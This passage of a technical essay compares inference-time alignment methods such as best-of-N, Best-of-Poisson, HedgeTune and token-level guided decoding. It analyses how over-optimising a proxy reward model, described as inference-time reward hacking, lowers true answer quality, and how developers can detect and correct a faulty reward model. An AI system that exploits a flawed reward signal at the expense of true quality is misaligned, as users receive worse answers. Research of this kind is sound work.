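| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Expected true reward | Win rate |
| Reward model's error | Average squared error | Share of pairs ranked wrongly |
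| Best-of-N with the best N | Can be suboptimal | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with N too large | True reward falls | Win rate can fall |

The results don't contradict each other, because a win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse an answer is. Suppose that in 100 answers, a method beats the reference model by one point 99 times and loses by 200 points once. Its win rate is 99%, but its average reward is about one point lower. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often the more natural measure because people supply comparisons, not numerical scores. That seems reasonable for everyday chat, but for advice about drug doses, the size of a mistake matters. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and Huang and colleagues also find best-of-N optimal with the right N.

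The case for the more complicated method is weaker in practice than in theory. Sriraman and Block note that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with an optimal choice of N usually had better results than that method or needed fewer samples.

They also propose a simple variant that is safe at large N. It draws N answers and returns a random one from the top $N/M$. With N = 64 and M = 8, it picks at random among the top eight. If M stays at 8 as N grows, the selection gets closer to a random draw from the best eighth, but no answer ever becomes more than eight times as likely as it was under the original model. The variant would return the overrated answer in the example at most 8 times in 10,000.

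Best-of-8 has the same cap and generates far fewer answers. But by the reward model's ranking, the variant's answer beats one from the reference model 93% of the time, compared with 89% for best-of-8. The developer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice unless people need performance to hold up as N grows.

### Finding the right strength

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Its remedy, HedgeTune, uses answers with both proxy and true scores to look for the N that gives the highest true reward. It can also keep N fixed and tune how strongly soft best-of-N favours high scores.

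They also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws one answer for each request plus a random number of extra answers that averages $\mu$. The developer can adjust the strength of selection continuously by changing $\mu$, whereas best-of-N jumps from one sample to two. If the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the exact optimal policy with the same average proxy reward.

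HedgeTune leaves the language model and the reward model unchanged, but it requires true scores. These would probably come from human judges or a stronger model, for responses to a sample of prompts similar to those users send.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem by which the true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, for any bounded true reward. This seems too strong. Suppose answers are good if their proxy scores lie between the median and the 90th percentile or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good answer with probability

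$$0.9^N - 0.5^N + 1 - 0.99^N$$

This is 41% at N = 1, 63% at N = 3, 29% at N = 25 and 99% at N = 500, so there are two turning points. The claim does hold for best-of-N if quality rises with the proxy score up to one point and falls after it. A developer should still test a wide range of N, because the first peak may not be the highest.

### Scores for unfinished answers

Token-level guidance can go wrong even if the reward model ranks every finished answer correctly. Rashid and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on whole answers can give arbitrary scores to unfinished ones. Its training loss compares only complete answers, so nothing determines the score of a fragment such as "Six minutes for". Best-of-N avoids this error because it scores only finished text. PPO's reward also comes from finished answers. Its critic scores unfinished ones, but training keeps correcting the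 critic as new rollouts finish.

Training the reward model on shortened answers, as PARGS does, helps only partly. Suppose the data contain three comparisons between answers: A beats B, B beats C, and B beats D. Suppose also that A, C and D begin with the same words. PARGS treats the opening of each preferred answer as the better opening, so the opening shared by A, C and D wins once and loses twice against B's. The reward model therefore learns to prefer B's opening, even though A is the best answer.

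Rashid and colleagues base their objection to Controlled Decoding, which uses average rewards, on the earlier example of a risky opening that leads equally often to rewards of 6 and −6 and a safe one that always leads to 4. The risky opening averages 0 and loses, although it can lead to the best answer. Its soft value is

$$V = \beta \log\left(\tfrac12 e^{6/\beta} + \tfrac12 e^{-6/\beta}\right)$$

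while the safe opening is worth 4 at every $\beta$:

| β | Value of the risky opening | Chance of the bad answer after it | Better opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.31 | 0.0006% | Risky |
| 2 | 4.62 | 0.25% | Risky |
| 3 | 3.97 | 1.8% | Safe |
| 5 | 2.97 | 8.3% | Safe |

The order reverses just below $\beta = 3$, where the bad answer is still very unlikely. At $\beta = 3$, steering gives the risky opening an average reward of 5.78, but moving the odds so far from 50:50 incurs a KL penalty of 1.81, which leaves 3.97. The objection to Controlled Decoding is therefore right when alignment is strong, but the average gives the right choice under weak alignment.

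FaRMA scores an opening by its best completion, so it prefers the risky opening at any $\beta$. Using the maximum also makes it more vulnerable to errors in the reward model. Suppose an opening has 100 equally likely completions, all with a true reward of 0, and the reward model's scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point. The average score is close to 0, and the soft value at $\beta = 1$ is about 0.5, but the highest score is about 2.5, so a perfectly trained FaRMA scorer would overrate this opening by about 2.5 points. Real networks may smooth out some of these errors, but taking the maximum exposes every token choice to the winner's curse.

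Errors in the values also add up over an answer. Madhow and colleagues prove a bound that uses the square root of the summed squared errors, so equal errors at 500 steps count about 22 times as much as the same error at one step.

Chittepu and colleagues found that best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the inference-time methods they tested. This could be partly because scores for finished answers are more reliable, but their comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

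### Correcting a faulty reward model

The reward model's score keeps rising during over-optimisation, so it can't reveal the problem. Whether developers align a model through training or at decoding time, they need an independent check, such as human judgements of a sample of answers.

A developer who finds a fault can respond faster when alignment happens at decoding time. A best-of-64 service can switch to best-of-8 with the next request, which saves compute and caps any answer's probability at 8 times its original value instead of 64. *ARGS* can lower the weight on the reward or set it to zero. The developer can swap in a corrected reward model as soon as it is ready, unless the method has its own scorer that must be retrained.

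When a model is trained with a faulty reward model, the effects of the errors stay in its weights. A developer can return to a version saved before the decline, and DeRa can weaken the alignment by mixing in the reference model. Both reduce the damage, but aligning the model to a better reward takes another training run.

Training does make it easier to catch the fault before users see it. The developer can measure true quality at several points in the run and release the best version. The developer can also collect new comparisons on the current model's answers and retrain the reward model between rounds. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, covering the same distance in $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score, or about $1.4\,b\,d$ for four rounds. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round sum to the total, neither of which Gao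 and colleagues tested.

A developer can inspect a decoding system before release too, but each test answer from best-of-64 requires generating 64 answers. Changing the reward model or N also produces a different system, and a change made in an emergency reaches users before anyone has tested it. Lowering N is the safer emergency measure, since a new reward model may have faults of its own.
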